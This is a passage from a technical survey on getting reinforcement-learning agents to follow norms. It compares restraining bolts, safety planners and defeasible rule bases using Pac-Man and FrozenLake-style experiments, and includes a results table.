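Much larger tests followed in 2026, when Neufeld and colleagues combined the bolts with neural networks. One set of norms obliges Pac-Man to eat a ghost before his score reaches 100, forbids eating ghosts, and requires him to give up a turn after eating one. The duty to eat has priority, so he should eat one ghost and then stop for a turn. The researchers trained 20 agents with each of two learning algorithms, and each agent played 10,000 games:

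| Average per game | Second algorithm, no norms | First algorithm (DQN), with norms | Second algorithm (PPO), with norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures to eat a ghost in time | 0.727 | 0.119 | 0.033 |
| Violations of the ban on eating | 3.64 | 0.86 | 1.10 |
| Failures to give up a turn | 3.39 | 0 | 0.003 |

Pac-Man trained with PPO skipped the required turn after only about 3 in every 1,000 ghosts he ate. This is far stronger evidence that agents can learn a fallback duty than a single path through the merchant's map. But the fallback is due almost at once, and the deadline belongs to a primary duty. None of the bolt experiments from 2024 to 2026 tests a repair with a distant deadline.

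Such a repair may be harder to learn. The agents in the table received a list of features, such as the positions of the ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues also trained agents on images of the game. These agents learned the duty to eat a ghost in time when it was imposed alone, but training failed whenever it conflicted with the ban. The penalty for not eating arrives long after the missed opportunity, so the agent struggles to connect the two. A robot penalized at the end of its shift for a turn it didn't take hours earlier would face the same problem.

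### Emergency plans

Adam and Eiter's planner leaves the trained policy in place and steps in only when the policy would break a norm. This requires no retraining, so the agent can keep working when somebody adds a norm. *OFTEN-DEEPRL* (Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that use neural networks, though it still needs a model of the environment.

A planner that looks several steps ahead could find the way to the depot, which the supervisor cannot do, but a deadline beyond the planning horizon would not affect its plan. According to the 2026 Pac-Man paper, both systems also handle only maintenance obligations, such as staying out of an area, and not duties to achieve something by a deadline. An emergency plan in this sense limits future violations but does not make amends for an earlier one.

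The same paper compares the methods on the plain ban on eating ghosts. Pac-Man broke the ban 0.19 times per game with Adam and Eiter's plans, 0.06 times with the neural-network extension, and 0.005 or 0.009 times with restraining bolts, depending on the learning algorithm. When the ban covered only one ghost, the rates were much closer, at 0.05 for the plans, 0.03 for the extension, and 0.024 or 0.053 for the bolts.

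Schmitt (2025) applies a similar combination of Q-learning and answer-set planning to contrary-to-duty obligations in an extended version of FrozenLake, a game about crossing a frozen lake without falling through the ice.

### What is lost without defeasible rules

Exceptions are easier to write in a defeasible rule base than with restraining bolts. A bolt handles a permission by adding a reward that exactly offsets the penalty for the permitted act, but the fallback's automaton still registers a violation. If some merchants had permission to enter dangerous areas, they would still lose 120 points for not unloading there. The drafter has to write the exception into both formulas, as with the simple unfolding of a chain. The bolts also have no constitutive rules, so every formula must spell out which actions count as negotiating.

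The temporal methods handle priorities better because the 2025 bolts, unlike the superiority relation, can rank any two norms, including a deadline and a ban that happen to conflict on one map. But a strict ranking can cause problems. In an example from the 2026 paper, a self-driving car whose highest priority is to avoid collisions never leaves the garage, because every journey carries some risk. Neufeld and colleagues therefore let a large improvement on a lesser norm outweigh a slight loss on a more important one.

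Explanations are harder to obtain with an automaton than with a theorem prover. The automaton records which norm the agent broke, but the reasons the norm applied are hard to find in the formula, and the learned Q-values do not show why the agent took a particular route.

Changing the norms also takes more work than editing a supervisor's rules. The 2024 bolts require retraining after any change, as Ciabattoni and Neufeld acknowledge in AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025). The 2025 version can switch a norm off and on because the agent has a separate Q-function for each one. In one test, a ban on cutting wood applied from the start, and a permission to cut one tree came into force after 15 steps. The merchant passed the first tree, cut the second and left the rest. The agent still needs new training for any norm it has never trained with.

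An automaton could also give the supervisor the memory it lacks. It would track whether a report is owed and how much time remains to make it, then pass this to the theorem prover as facts. The rule base would still decide whether the robot had violated a duty, so an exception to the duty would also cancel the repair. The robot would still have to train with the automaton's state to learn when to turn back.
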